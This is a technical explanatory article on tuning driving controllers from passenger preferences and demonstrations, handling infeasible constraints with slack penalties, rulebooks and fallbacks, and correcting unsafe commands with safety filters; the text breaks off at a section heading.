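The objective fitted to 20 comparisons predicted 90.6 percent of the test choices, but its controller took a median of 16 steps to settle the masses, compared with 10 for random weights. In its worst run, the masses had not settled after 30 steps. Accurate prediction did not ensure good control, probably because the test pairs resembled the recorded runs, whereas the optimizer searches the much larger set of allowed trajectories for the one with the lowest fitted cost. If the fitted cost is wrongly low for some of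 these trajectories, the optimizer will tend to pick one of them.

The peak forces have a different cause. The fit succeeded, but the formula ranked faster settling higher and took no account of force. Without the tie-break, 1,000 comparisons halved the median settling time and raised the average peak force from 0.52 to 6.38. Under the first study's limit, the optimizer could not have commanded a force above 1.

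### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

El Hasnaouy and colleagues note in their follow-up that these experiments took hundreds of comparisons to learn an objective that beat the controllers that produced the recorded runs. Few passengers would answer that many questions. The follow-up uses active learning, in which software picks the questions whose answers should help most.

One of its two methods picks from a pool of recorded pairs by scoring each pair as uncertainty times diversity. Uncertainty is 0.5 − |P − 0.5|, where P is the current model's probability that one trajectory is chosen over the other, so it is highest when the two are equally likely to be chosen. Uncertainty alone would favor pairs of nearly identical trajectories, such as stops at 2.0 and 2.01 m/s², which are hard to choose between and add almost no information. Diversity is therefore the distance between the two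 trajectories plus the pair's distance from the most similar pair already answered.

The other method creates new pairs by picking a starting state far from earlier ones, then running the current learned controller and a randomly chosen alternative from there. The comparison is useful only if both runs start from the same state. If one car has to stop from 15 m/s and another is already parked, a passenger may well prefer the parked car, but that answer gives no information about how to brake.

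El Hasnaouy and colleagues again used the masses and the settling-time formula, this time with force limits. Each method started with 20 answered comparisons and selected 20 more to be answered. Over 200 test runs, the masses settled in 8.48 steps on average with the first method and 9.55 with the second. A controller trained on 300 comparisons took 8.86 steps, so 40 well-chosen comparisons worked about as well as 300.

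However, the count of 40 does not include the choices between candidate objectives. After every new answer, the software fitted two candidates and kept the one whose controller settled faster in the worst of ten simulated runs. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a person would have to make this choice too.

Preferential Bayesian optimization searches the planner's weights directly, without first fitting a cost function to trajectories. The passenger rides with one set of weights, then another, and says which drive was better. The software models the passenger's satisfaction as an unknown function of the weights and estimates it, with a degree of uncertainty, for every setting, including untried ones. The method avoids the mismatch between recorded runs and plans because the passenger judges what the whole controller does, but each comparison takes two drives.

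Theiner and colleagues used this method in 2025 to tune five weights of a driving planner, covering speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) both along and across the road. They assume that errors in the passenger's judgment are normally distributed, which gives a choice curve very similar to the logistic one. For each question, the software picks the pair whose better option has the highest expected satisfaction.

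Searching for five weights without prior information is slow, so Theiner and colleagues built a probabilistic model of how people drive on real roads and used it as a "virtual decision-maker" to answer some of the questions. They advise caution with the model's answers because these don't come from the passenger whose preferences the planner is supposed to learn.

In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) replaced the virtual answers with numerical scores. Before collecting any preferences, software scored 100 simulated drives by how closely they resembled ordinary human driving. A search that used only preferences needed 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives, to match what the new method had achieved from the scores alone.

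Both studies simulated the passenger. The later study used a model of one driver, which always preferred the drive closer to that driver's own style. With a real passenger, the best setting is unknown, so nobody can measure how far a result falls short of it. A real passenger would also have to sit through the bad settings, and the 2026 method proposed fewer of them. The planner's constraints stayed fixed during the search, although other researchers use preferences to set limits as well.

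### Learning from demonstrations

Many objectives could explain why a driver approaching the stopped vehicle brakes at 2 m/s². The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that infinitely many reward functions are consistent with an expert's behavior. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what became a standard way to choose among them. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behavior. Their method describes each trajectory by features, such as its total squared acceleration and its duration, and looks for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, which favors no trajectory more than the match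 requires. Written with costs, it is

P(A) = exp(−σ(A)) / Σ exp(−σ(B))

where σ is a weighted sum of the features and the sum runs over every trajectory B that the driver could have taken, including A itself.

If there are only two possible trajectories, this is the logistic preference model, and the gentle and late stops again have probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. If the driver could also have braked at 3 m/s² from the start, which has a cost of 4.25 with the same weights, the probabilities become 41 percent for the gentle stop, 6 percent for the late one and 53 percent for the new one. The result of the fit therefore depends on which alternatives the software includes.

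To fit the weights, the software compares the average features of the demonstrations with those the model predicts. If the model predicts harder braking than the drivers used, the software increases the penalty weight on braking. The fit is complete when the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to route choice, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the model's predicted route shared an average of 79 percent of its distance with the driver's route. The fastest route shared 72 percent.

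A vehicle can move along infinitely many trajectories, so Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, have the planner generate a limited set of candidates at each recorded instant. They treat the candidate closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice. DriveIRL, a planner for city driving, also learns from demonstrations to rank generated candidates.

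The vehicles are motorized chairs, and the task is to keep two of them side by side so that the passengers can talk. Ten pairs of people drove for 409 minutes in total along an office corridor, with and without obstacles. A separate safety layer, which the learned weights cannot override, permits a move only if the chair could still brake in time.

In simulation, the planner kept the pair in a conversational formation 81 to 92 percent of the time in a clear corridor, depending on direction, compared with 53 to 56 percent for the human drivers. The drivers alternated between two formations, while the planner stayed with one and varied far less. The learning model treats a driver's inconsistency as random, but the planner always picks the option that scores best, so it can follow the drivers' average preferences more strictly than they did. The study did not test whether passengers would like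 the result.

In *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning*, Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2020) state that methods like theirs, which learn from demonstrations, require the recorded driving to represent desirable behavior. Learning from comparisons avoids this assumption. In the 2020 planner, learning only affects the choice among plans that already satisfy the safety constraints and traffic rules, so a driver who speeds won't teach the car to speed. But someone who drives fast may want to be driven slowly, and a recording of their driving won't show that.

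### What the choices leave undetermined

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest cost. *3DIOC* (2024), which infers quadratic costs from recorded trajectories, can therefore recover the weights only up to a common factor. In the logistic model, a larger common factor describes a person who chooses more consistently, but comparisons alone often determine the factor poorly. Krupa and colleagues restrict the factor by requiring one of the weights to be at least 1.

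The factor that scales the learned weights is harmless when all the limits are hard, but it matters when the designer adds a soft constraint with a fixed penalty. If the learned weights double and the penalty stays the same, the penalty counts half as much relative to the learned terms.

The mathematical form of the cost can also be uncertain. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) gives the example of penalizing a command *a* by a² or by a⁴. If nothing prevents *a* from being zero, zero is the best choice under both, so recordings of a car cruising on an empty road can't distinguish them. The two penalties differ once the car has to brake. Squared acceleration penalizes the late stop three times as much as the gentle one, and the fourth power penalizes it 27 times as much.

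Different costs can lead to the same behavior in every situation. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) shows that this can happen when a system has fewer commands than state variables. The braking car has one command (acceleration) and two state variables (the gap *d* and the speed *v*). Suppose 2*dv* is added to its cost at every moment, and the square of the final gap is added to its terminal cost. Because the gap shrinks at speed *v*, these additions raise the total cost of every trajectory by the square of the initial gap, here 3,600, so the best trajectory stays the same. An engineer who read the new weights as a description of the passenger would wrongly conclude that the passenger cares about gap times speed.

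The learned weights therefore do not always have to match the true ones. In the first masses experiment, they often looked quite different, and the controller still performed well.

Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose a passenger compares pairs of drives, and in every pair the car that brakes harder also stops closer to the vehicle ahead. The passenger prefers the other car, but nobody can tell from the answers whether braking or distance is the reason. The fit may put all the weight on braking, and the optimizer may then find a trajectory that brakes softly and stops very close. In Mo and colleagues' simulations, acceleration also contributed to motion sickness, so different weightings of acceleration and motion sickness could explain similar choices.

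*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) systematically studied errors in rewards learned from human preferences. Irrelevant features, inconsistent answers and missing information about the state all made these errors worse. Software that optimized the faulty rewards moved away from the situations in the training data and scored well on the learned reward but badly on the true one.

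Trajectories that nobody was shown cause a similar problem. The drivers in Morales and Ferreri's study almost always moved at a steady pace, but the planner has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. A fit based only on cruising would not have penalized standing still. Morales and Ferreri knew what was missing, so they could correct for it by drawing a quarter of their training samples from moments when the chairs were moving at less than 0.6 m/s. Hard constraints can exclude some unfamiliar trajectories, but the controller still relies on the fitted cost to choose among those they permit.

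Finally, driving preferences differ between people. Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*, fitted a planner to each of four people in a driving simulator. The estimated minimum distance to other vehicles ranged from 5.89 to 13.6 m, and the typical peak sideways acceleration from 1.49 to 7.28 m/s². The highest acceleration came from a driver with professional test-driving training and raised the average of the four to about 3.6 m/s², more than any of the other three used. An objective fitted to pooled data could therefore give most passengers a rougher ride than they would choose.

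The demonstrations in all of these studies came from real people: 25 taxi drivers, 20 chair drivers, and groups of four and five in driving simulators. The comparisons in the work by Krupa, El Hasnaouy, Theiner and Mo and their colleagues all came from formulas or simulated passengers. A formula gives the same answer every time, but a passenger who is tired, distracted or undecided may not, so the 40 or 1,000 comparisons that were enough for a formula may be too few for such a passenger.

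## What happens when no plan meets every limit

Recursive feasibility holds only while the model, limits and predictions match the proof's assumptions. When they don't, the optimization problem can have no solution, even though the vehicle still needs a command within a fraction of a second. Designers prepare for this by softening some limits, ranking the limits by importance, or adding a fallback behavior for when the main planner returns no acceptable plan.

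### How a controller runs out of permitted plans

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s must stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, a distance of 22.5 m at that speed. A van cuts in 14 m ahead. Every plan starts from the present gap and so breaks the following-distance limit at its first step, which makes the problem infeasible. The car may still be in no danger. If the van is also travelling at 15 m/s, the car can restore the gap by slowing down briefly.

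A gust that pushes a vehicle past its lane-keeping limit also leaves the controller with no plan that meets every limit. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) states that infeasibility is to be expected whenever a controller uses a linear model for a nonlinear system, because of disturbances, model error or errors in the estimated state. An error in the estimate can make the problem infeasible even when the machine itself is within its limits.

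The optimizer can also run out of time before it finds a permitted plan, even when one exists. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a research planner at Torc Robotics that has to produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Over 28,131 plans in simulated traffic, the median time was 28 milliseconds, but 1 percent took more than a second. The slowest took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 86 m.

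### Softening a limit

Engineers call the permitted violation ε in a soft constraint a slack variable. With one slack variable per step, the problem becomes

minimize J + ρ Σ εₖ

subject to cₖ ≤ εₖ and εₖ ≥ 0 at every step k

where ρ is the penalty weight. The optimizer has no reason to make εₖ larger than necessary, so it equals max(0, cₖ), the amount by which the plan breaks the limit. After the van cuts in, plans with a short gap are expensive but available, and the optimizer can return one.

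Physical limits have to stay hard because adding a penalty to the objective does not make the brakes any stronger. Softening the other limits may still not be enough to make the problem feasible. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) points out that an unexpected disturbance can leave the problem infeasible if plans must still end in a terminal set. For example, a car moving at 15 m/s, 10 m from a stopped vehicle, cannot reach its terminal set within a one-second horizon, so softening only the collision constraint would not make the problem feasible.

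Softening also creates a risk that the optimizer will break a limit it could have met. A penalty is exact if it prevents this, so that the soft problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. Suppose a car's objective rewards speed, and the car has a soft speed limit. It minimizes

−w·v + ρ·max(0, v − v_max)

where w is the weight on speed. Below the limit, each extra meter per second lowers the total by w. Above the limit, it still lowers the total by w but also adds ρ. If ρ is greater than w, the best speed is exactly v_max. If they are equal, every speed from v_max upward scores the same. If ρ is smaller than w, going faster always scores better. The car therefore respects the limit only if ρ ≥ w.

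With ρ = 1 and a limit of 16 m/s, the totals are as follows. Lower is better.

| Speed | Total when w = 0.4 | Total when w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | −6.0 | −30 |
| 16 m/s | −6.4 | −32 |
| 20 m/s | −4.0 | −36 |

When learning raises w from 0.4 to 2, the speed limit no longer restrains the car. The car accelerates until it reaches some hard limit, such as its top speed, even though nobody has changed the speed limit or its penalty.

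For other objectives, the threshold is the limit's multiplier, or shadow price: the rate at which the best achievable total would improve if the designer loosened the limit slightly. In the example it is w. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) discusses exact penalties for MPC. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states that, for whole trajectories, the weight on each limit must be at least as large as that limit's largest multiplier. Designers rarely know the multipliers in advance, as *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) notes, so they tend to choose very large weights. However, *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear penalty does harm, and the 2022 paper on unbounded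 disturbances warns that large penalties can weaken stability.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) measured how the weight on comfort affected controllers for heating and cooling buildings. With a weight of 10,000 or 100,000, the soft version scored within 0.2 percent of the hard one. With 3,000, it used 3 percent less energy but caused six times the comfort loss. With 1,000, it effectively stopped maintaining comfort, and its overall score was about 17 times as bad. On a second set of 48 buildings, the weight of 10,000 scored 3.9 percent worse than the hard constraint on average and 11.6 percent worse in Phoenix. The shadow price varied with the building and the climate, as a car's would vary with the road and the traffic.

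Many planners square the violation instead. The car in the example would then exceed the limit by w/(2ρ), which is 0.2 m/s when w is 0.4 and 1 m/s when w is 2. Learning can't suddenly make a squared penalty ineffective, but the car always speeds a little. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the objective pushes against a limit, no finite weight makes a squared penalty exact. The Torc planner uses squared penalties anyway because its solver handled them more reliably.

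### Why the scale of a learned objective has to be fixed

Weights in the logistic preference model also grow with the consistency of a person's answers, so the jump from 0.4 to 2 need not mean that the passenger wants to go faster. Two passengers with the same tastes might each compare pairs of drives that differ only in that one is 1 m/s faster. If one passenger picks the faster drive 60 percent of the time and the other 88 percent, their fitted weights on speed are 0.4 and 2, and all their other weights differ by the same factor of five. With a soft speed limit and ρ = 1, only the more consistent passenger's car exceeds the limit.

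*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses the same problem in learning people's costs for different allocations of resources. It attaches known payments to the options, because money has a fixed value against which these costs can be measured. Paying a car's passengers to answer questions would be impractical, so designers usually fix the scale by convention.

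Mo and colleagues require the three learned weights to be positive and sum to one. A similar rule in the speed example would cap w at 1, so any ρ above 1 would be enough whatever the passenger answered. Krupa and colleagues require one weight to be at least 1, which doesn't have this effect because it sets no maximum. A designer can also recalculate ρ after each update to the learned weights.

Fixing the scale of the learned weights prevents the penalty from weakening just because a passenger chooses consistently. The balance among the weights can still change, and so can the traffic, so the designer has to choose ρ for the largest multiplier that any allowed weights could produce. If that number is hard to calculate, the designer can keep the limit out of the weighted sum.

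### Ranking the limits

A strict priority order, which mathematicians call lexicographic, handles the limits one at a time instead of weighing them against each other. The optimizer first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important limit. Among the plans that achieve that minimum, it then minimizes the violation of the next limit, and so on down the list. The learned objective chooses among the plans that are left. In the speed example, this order rules out every speed above v_max, and the learned objective then picks v_max itself, whether w is 0.4, 2 or 2,000.

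Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a flexible form of this idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that returns zero for an outcome that complies and a larger number for a worse violation. A speed rule might return the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. A rule about harming people might return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, because a car must still choose the least terrible outcome when every outcome is terrible.

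A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less. For example, a car that cannot stop for an obstacle may swerve across a double line into an empty lane, because avoiding collisions ranks above staying on its side of the line. The ranking can be incomplete. If nobody has ranked lane keeping against clearance from parked cars, the rulebook permits either squeezing past within the lane or crossing the line to leave more room. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a strict priority order and a weighted sum are both special cases, the first with every rule on its own level and the second with all rules on the same level.

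The ranking of rules can affect how severe a crash is. Censi and colleagues simulated a car moving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. Its braking was capped at 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher expected speed. The optimizer worked correctly in both cases, and engineering alone cannot settle whether avoiding blame is worth a harder impact. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation should set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability.

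They also propose learning some low-ranked rules from data, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, and say that the higher-ranked safety rules would prevent harm even if the data were malicious. But those rules protect only against the dangers they describe. If the top rule forbids contact and the car learns a clearance of zero, it may pass within a centimeter of a parked car.

Software can also learn how to rank the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a method that starts from a default rulebook and swaps the priorities of groups of rules so that the ranking agrees better with human judgments of recorded trajectories. The ranking for an ambulance on duty, for instance, might put progress above staying on its own side of the road. A designer who wants collision avoidance to keep the highest priority has to exclude it from the swaps.

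A strict order has its own drawbacks. The smallest improvement in compliance with a high-ranked rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it, so a car might brake violently to shorten its time over the speed limit by a tenth of a second. The list of rules can also be long. Censi and colleagues had about 15 in their production code and estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Even if designers group the rules into a few levels, the optimizer must solve one problem per level and one more for the objective, all within a tenth of a second.

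To save time, designers often imitate a strict order with a single weighted sum, giving safety, legal and comfort violations weights such as 1,000, 100 and 10. The Torc team's paper on weight certificates tests when this gives exactly the same plan as the strict order. Even the lowest-ranked limit has to outweigh the objective, so in two types of scene where the comfort weight mattered, it had to be at least about 89 rather than the usual 10. The right weights also changed over time. In one episode that the researchers examined every tenth of a second, weights that matched the strict order at one step still matched it at the next in only 9 of 82 cases. The practical harm was less clear, because in simulated driving, specially calculated weights did better than the usual ones in five types of scene, worse in four and the same in two.

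The Torc planner uses widely separated weights, with collision avoidance in the heaviest group. It still relaxed its collision limit on 2.5 percent of steps, compared with 1.6 percent for the speed limit. The traffic may have tested the collision limit more often, so these figures don't show that the planner put speed limits first. Relaxing the collision limit also means breaking a minimum distance, which is not the same as crashing. But the collision limit is still a soft limit, because the planner can break it despite the very large penalty.

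### Giving up comfort before safety

*Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (Prignoli, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for cruise control and lane changes. The collision constraint stays hard, and the designer ranks combinations of other limits that the controller may relax. In the earlier example, a van cuts in 14 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. For comfort, the car might normally brake at no more than 2 m/s².

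| Van's steady speed | Distance the car gains on the van, braking at 2 m/s² | Distance gained, braking at 6 m/s² | What the car has to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 2.25 m | 0.75 m | Its following distance |
| 5 m/s | 25 m | 8.3 m | Following distance and gentle braking |
| 0 m/s | 56.25 m | 18.75 m | Staying in its lane, and gentle steering |

These numbers are illustrative, but the order in the last column comes from Prignoli and colleagues. At each step, their controller checks whether the other vehicle has come closer than earlier predictions allowed. If it has not, all the limits apply. Otherwise, a neural network predicts which combinations of limits, if relaxed, would make the problem solvable, and the controller picks the lowest-ranked of these, so it relaxes comfort first. A second network estimates how far to relax each limit in that combination. The controller then optimizes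 its normal objective under the relaxed limits. The size of the objective's weights doesn't affect which limits the controller relaxes, so a learned objective would be safe to use here even without a fixed scale.

Prignoli and colleagues argue that this is more flexible than a strict order with one fixed list of hard and soft limits, because braking may be the right response to one cut-in and a lane change to another. They tested the controller on two simulated highway cut-ins built from recorded traffic, and it avoided a collision in both. In the cruise-control test, it first relaxed the limits on following distance and braking comfort, then restored the gap with comfortable braking once the danger had passed.

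The proof that the hard limits hold assumes that the networks' errors and the other driver's unexpected actions stay within known bounds. If the other driver deviates too far from what was expected, the algorithm reports a failure and exits, so the car needs a fallback. The algorithm would also fail in the table's last case if another vehicle occupied the next lane, because no combination of relaxed limits would avoid a collision.

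### Falling back

After a timeout, a controller can often follow the rest of its previous plan, which it has already checked. This works less well after a cut-in, because the previous plan may lead straight into the van. Designers therefore also prepare simple maneuvers, such as braking in the lane or pulling over. A maneuver that suits most failures can still be dangerous in a particular one, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

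The Torc planner brakes gently when the solver fails, which happened in 163 of 28,131 attempts. Hajieghrary and colleagues also tried stopping the solver after 90 milliseconds and using the best plan found so far. This cut the longest wait from 5.74 seconds to 104 milliseconds. The solver reached the 90-millisecond limit in 11.9 percent of attempts.

An unfinished plan may be physically impossible. In a separate run of 50 scenes, the next position in such a plan was usually within a millimeter of where the dynamics model would put the vehicle, but in the worst case it was 15.5 m away. A vehicle can't jump that far in a tenth of a second, so such a plan gives no reason to think its first command is safe. The planner now recalculates the next position from the command before moving the simulated vehicle, which makes the motion physically consistent, but the command still comes from a search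 the planner cut short.

### Learned weights and a fallback in the same car

Mo and colleagues simulated a highway car that combines a learned objective, soft and hard limits, a fallback and a separate supervisor. Each of its three simulated passengers is represented by a formula for satisfaction. Alice's score is the car's speed. Bob's score rises with speed and falls with acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey's score rises with speed but collapses once her sickness reaches 1. Each passenger can have low, medium or high susceptibility to motion sickness, which makes nine cases.

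In each case, the car drove 256 one-minute learning episodes among 18 other vehicles. The software treated the episode with the higher average score as the preferred one and updated the weights after every eight episodes. The scores below are averages over four test drives, first with equal weights and then with the final learned weights.

| Passenger | Susceptibility | Weight on speed | Weight on sickness | Weight on acceleration | Score before | Score after |
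|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Low | 0.865 | 0.098 | 0.037 | 17.343 | 18.815 |
| Alice | Medium | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 19.822 | 20.071 |
| Alice | High | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 17.942 | 19.839 |
| Bob | Low | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 | 15.433 | 15.486 |
| Bob | Medium | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 15.846 | 15.095 |
| Bob | High | 0.550 | 0.027 | 0.423 | 13.781 | 14.089 |
| Zoey | Low | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.032 | 0.693 | 0.761 |
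| Zoey | Medium | 0.823 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.747 | 0.756 |
| Zoey | High | 0.610 | 0.059 | 0.331 | 0.746 | −33.250 |

The average score rose in seven of the nine cases, but each case had only four test drives, so a single drive could decide the result. For Alice with low or medium susceptibility, three of the four drives did not improve.

Zoey's last row comes from one drive in which her sickness peaked at 1.079. Mo and colleagues had anticipated the threshold by making the sickness cost climb steeply between 0.75 and 1. This was in effect a soft constraint, but learning could change its weight, which ended at 0.059, too low to outweigh the benefit of speed. A hard limit on predicted sickness would express what Zoey wants more directly, but it would also need a softened version because sickness fades slowly. Once her sickness had passed 1, no command could bring it back below 1 immediately,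 so every plan would be infeasible.

The penalty on collision risk was better protected, because learning could not change its weight or raise the sum of the other weights. The learned balance still affected how close the car came to a collision. With Alice at high susceptibility, the shortest time to collision in a test drive averaged 1.55 seconds, and the supervisor stepped in on 4.3 percent of steps. With Bob at high susceptibility, the figures were 3.81 seconds and 0.6 percent.

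The full system had no collisions in its 3,492 episodes, but on 49 steps the supervisor found no command that passed its own check. On those steps, it chose the command that delayed the predicted violation longest. A version without the acceleration term had one collision during its 2,304 learning episodes.

The car also exceeded its motion limits on 106 steps, or about one in 7,900. Ninety of these violations occurred when the optimizer failed and the fallback took over, and the other 16 when the supervisor overrode the plan, so none came from a plan that the optimizer had completed. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2.

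The fallback holds the car's speed and steers it back toward the direction of the road. It calculates the steering with a simple rule that does not limit sideways acceleration. The supervisor checks the fallback's commands for collisions and road edges but not for acceleration. At highway speed, even small steering angles can produce high sideways acceleration. A car with its axles 2.7 m apart, moving at 20 m/s, reaches 2.2 m/s² with its front wheels turned by less than 1 degree, and 11.7 m/s² at about 4.5 degrees.

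Ordinary tires can't usually provide 11.7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, even on a dry road. The simulated car followed its steering anyway, because its model doesn't include tire grip. A real car would slide off the path that the supervisor had checked for collisions. A fallback that ignores the motion limits can therefore make the collision check unreliable as well as the passenger uncomfortable.

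Mo and colleagues conclude that the fallback and the supervisor must enforce the same motion constraints as the planner before the system goes into a physical car. The fallback could cap the steering angle according to speed, and the supervisor could remove from its list any command that would break a limit at the current speed. Sometimes avoiding a crash will take more than 2.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, and exceeding that figure is reasonable if the tires have enough grip. The designer can then set a higher emergency limit for all three components, much as Prignoli and colleagues cap how far their controller may relax each comfort limit.

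## Safety filters that correct unsafe commands

The supervisor in Mo and colleagues' car chooses a command from a fixed list when a plan fails its check. A safety filter can make smaller corrections. It takes the command that the main controller proposes and returns the closest one that keeps the machine in its safe set, the states from which the machine can keep satisfying its hard constraints. The filter needs only the command, so the proposal can come from a planner with a preference-learned objective, a neural network or a human driver.

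At every control step, the filter solves this problem:

minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to u keeping the state in the safe set and staying within the actuators' limits

The optimizer often chooses only one command, so its problem can be much smaller than a planner's. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The slowest computation took 28 microseconds.

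### A barrier function for the braking car

The car approaching a stopped vehicle is in its safe set if the gap d is at least the stopping distance v²/12. Let

h = d − v²/12

This is the room, in meters, that the car would have left after braking fully from now on. The gap shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at rate a, so h changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − va/6

At 15 m/s, holding speed uses up 15 m of this room per second. Braking at 6 m/s² leaves h unchanged.

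A control barrier function (CBF) makes the filter's correction gradual by limiting how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −γh

The less room is left, the more slowly the car may use it up. Substituting ḣ and solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ 6γh/v − 6

The table shows the highest acceleration this allows at 15 m/s, in m/s², for three values of γ (per second).

| Gap | h | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
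| 40 m | 21.25 m | −1.75 | +2.5 | +11 |
| 30 m | 11.25 m | −3.75 | −1.5 | +3 |
| 20 m | 1.25 m | −5.75 | −5.5 | −5 |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

If the proposed acceleration is below the limit, the filter passes it through. Otherwise it returns the limit, which is the closest permitted command. Suppose the main controller keeps proposing to hold speed. With γ = 1, the filter starts braking at a gap of 33.75 m, and the braking builds to a peak of about 4.9 m/s². A filter that brakes only at the last moment would start at 18.75 m and brake at 6 m/s². Designers usually set γ by hand, but they can tune it using people's preferences.

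If ḣ never falls below −γh, then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so h can't become negative. The safety proof also requires that every safe state have a command that satisfies this condition. The car always has one, because the limit is never below −6 m/s² while h is non-negative, and the brakes can deliver that.

With a less careful choice of h, the filter can require more braking than the car can deliver. If the designer uses the gap alone, h = d, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition can't directly restrict the command. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe a standard remedy, which applies a second condition of the same form to ḣ + γh. With both rates set to 1 per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s with a 20 m gap would have to brake at 10 m/s². The car can still stop in time, but its brakes aren't strong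 enough to satisfy the filter's condition.

### Three ways to find a safe set

Few systems have a formula as simple as v²/12. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compare barrier functions with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which calculates the safe set from the dynamics model. For each state x, it finds

V(x) = the maximum over all command sequences of the minimum over time of ℓ

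where ℓ is the distance from breaking the constraint. For the braking car, ℓ is the gap. Full braking keeps the smallest gap as large as possible, at d − v²/12, so V is the same function as h. If V is negative, no sequence of commands can prevent a violation. The states where V is zero or more therefore form the largest possible safe set.

The classical method computes V on a grid of states. With 100 values per state variable, the braking car needs 10,000 grid points, while a car model with five state variables needs 10 billion. Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch say the method is usually practical only for systems with fewer than six state variables.

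A predictive filter looks for a backup plan at every step, which avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which the plan must start with the proposed command, respect the limits and end in a terminal set. The filter passes the command if such a plan exists. Otherwise, the optimizer finds the closest first command that has one.

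For example, suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 22 m from the stopped vehicle, and the controller outputs a command to hold speed for a quarter of a second. This would reduce the gap to 18.25 m, but the car needs 18.75 m to stop. The closest command with a backup plan is to brake at about 0.8 m/s². If the controller outputs a command to hold speed again at the next step, the filter will have to brake much harder.

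The backup plan only has to be safe, so it can be short and uncomfortable. The main controller can look much further ahead to give a smooth ride. The shifting argument from MPC shows that a backup plan will also exist at the next step. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) adds that the filter can recover the largest safe set as its horizon goes to infinity.

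| Method | What it needs | What it computes | What it proves if the model is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A dynamics model and a valid h | One command per step | h never becomes negative |
| Reachability analysis | A dynamics model, usually with few state variables | V for every state in advance, then a lookup at each step | The system can stay safe from every state where this is possible |
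| Predictive filter | A dynamics model and a terminal set with a known safe action | A backup plan at each step | A backup plan will exist at every later step |

In their 2019 paper, Wabersich and colleagues also cover inexact models. They assume that the model error stays within a known range with a chosen probability, and prove that the limits hold with chosen probabilities rather than with certainty.

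Designers can combine these methods, for example by using V as the h in a barrier condition, which changes how the filter intervenes. Filters based on reachability often pass every command until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to the safest command available. Wang and colleagues note that this approach interferes least in principle, but can cause rapid switching and erratic motion if the main controller keeps pushing the system toward the edge.

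### How two filters coped with model error

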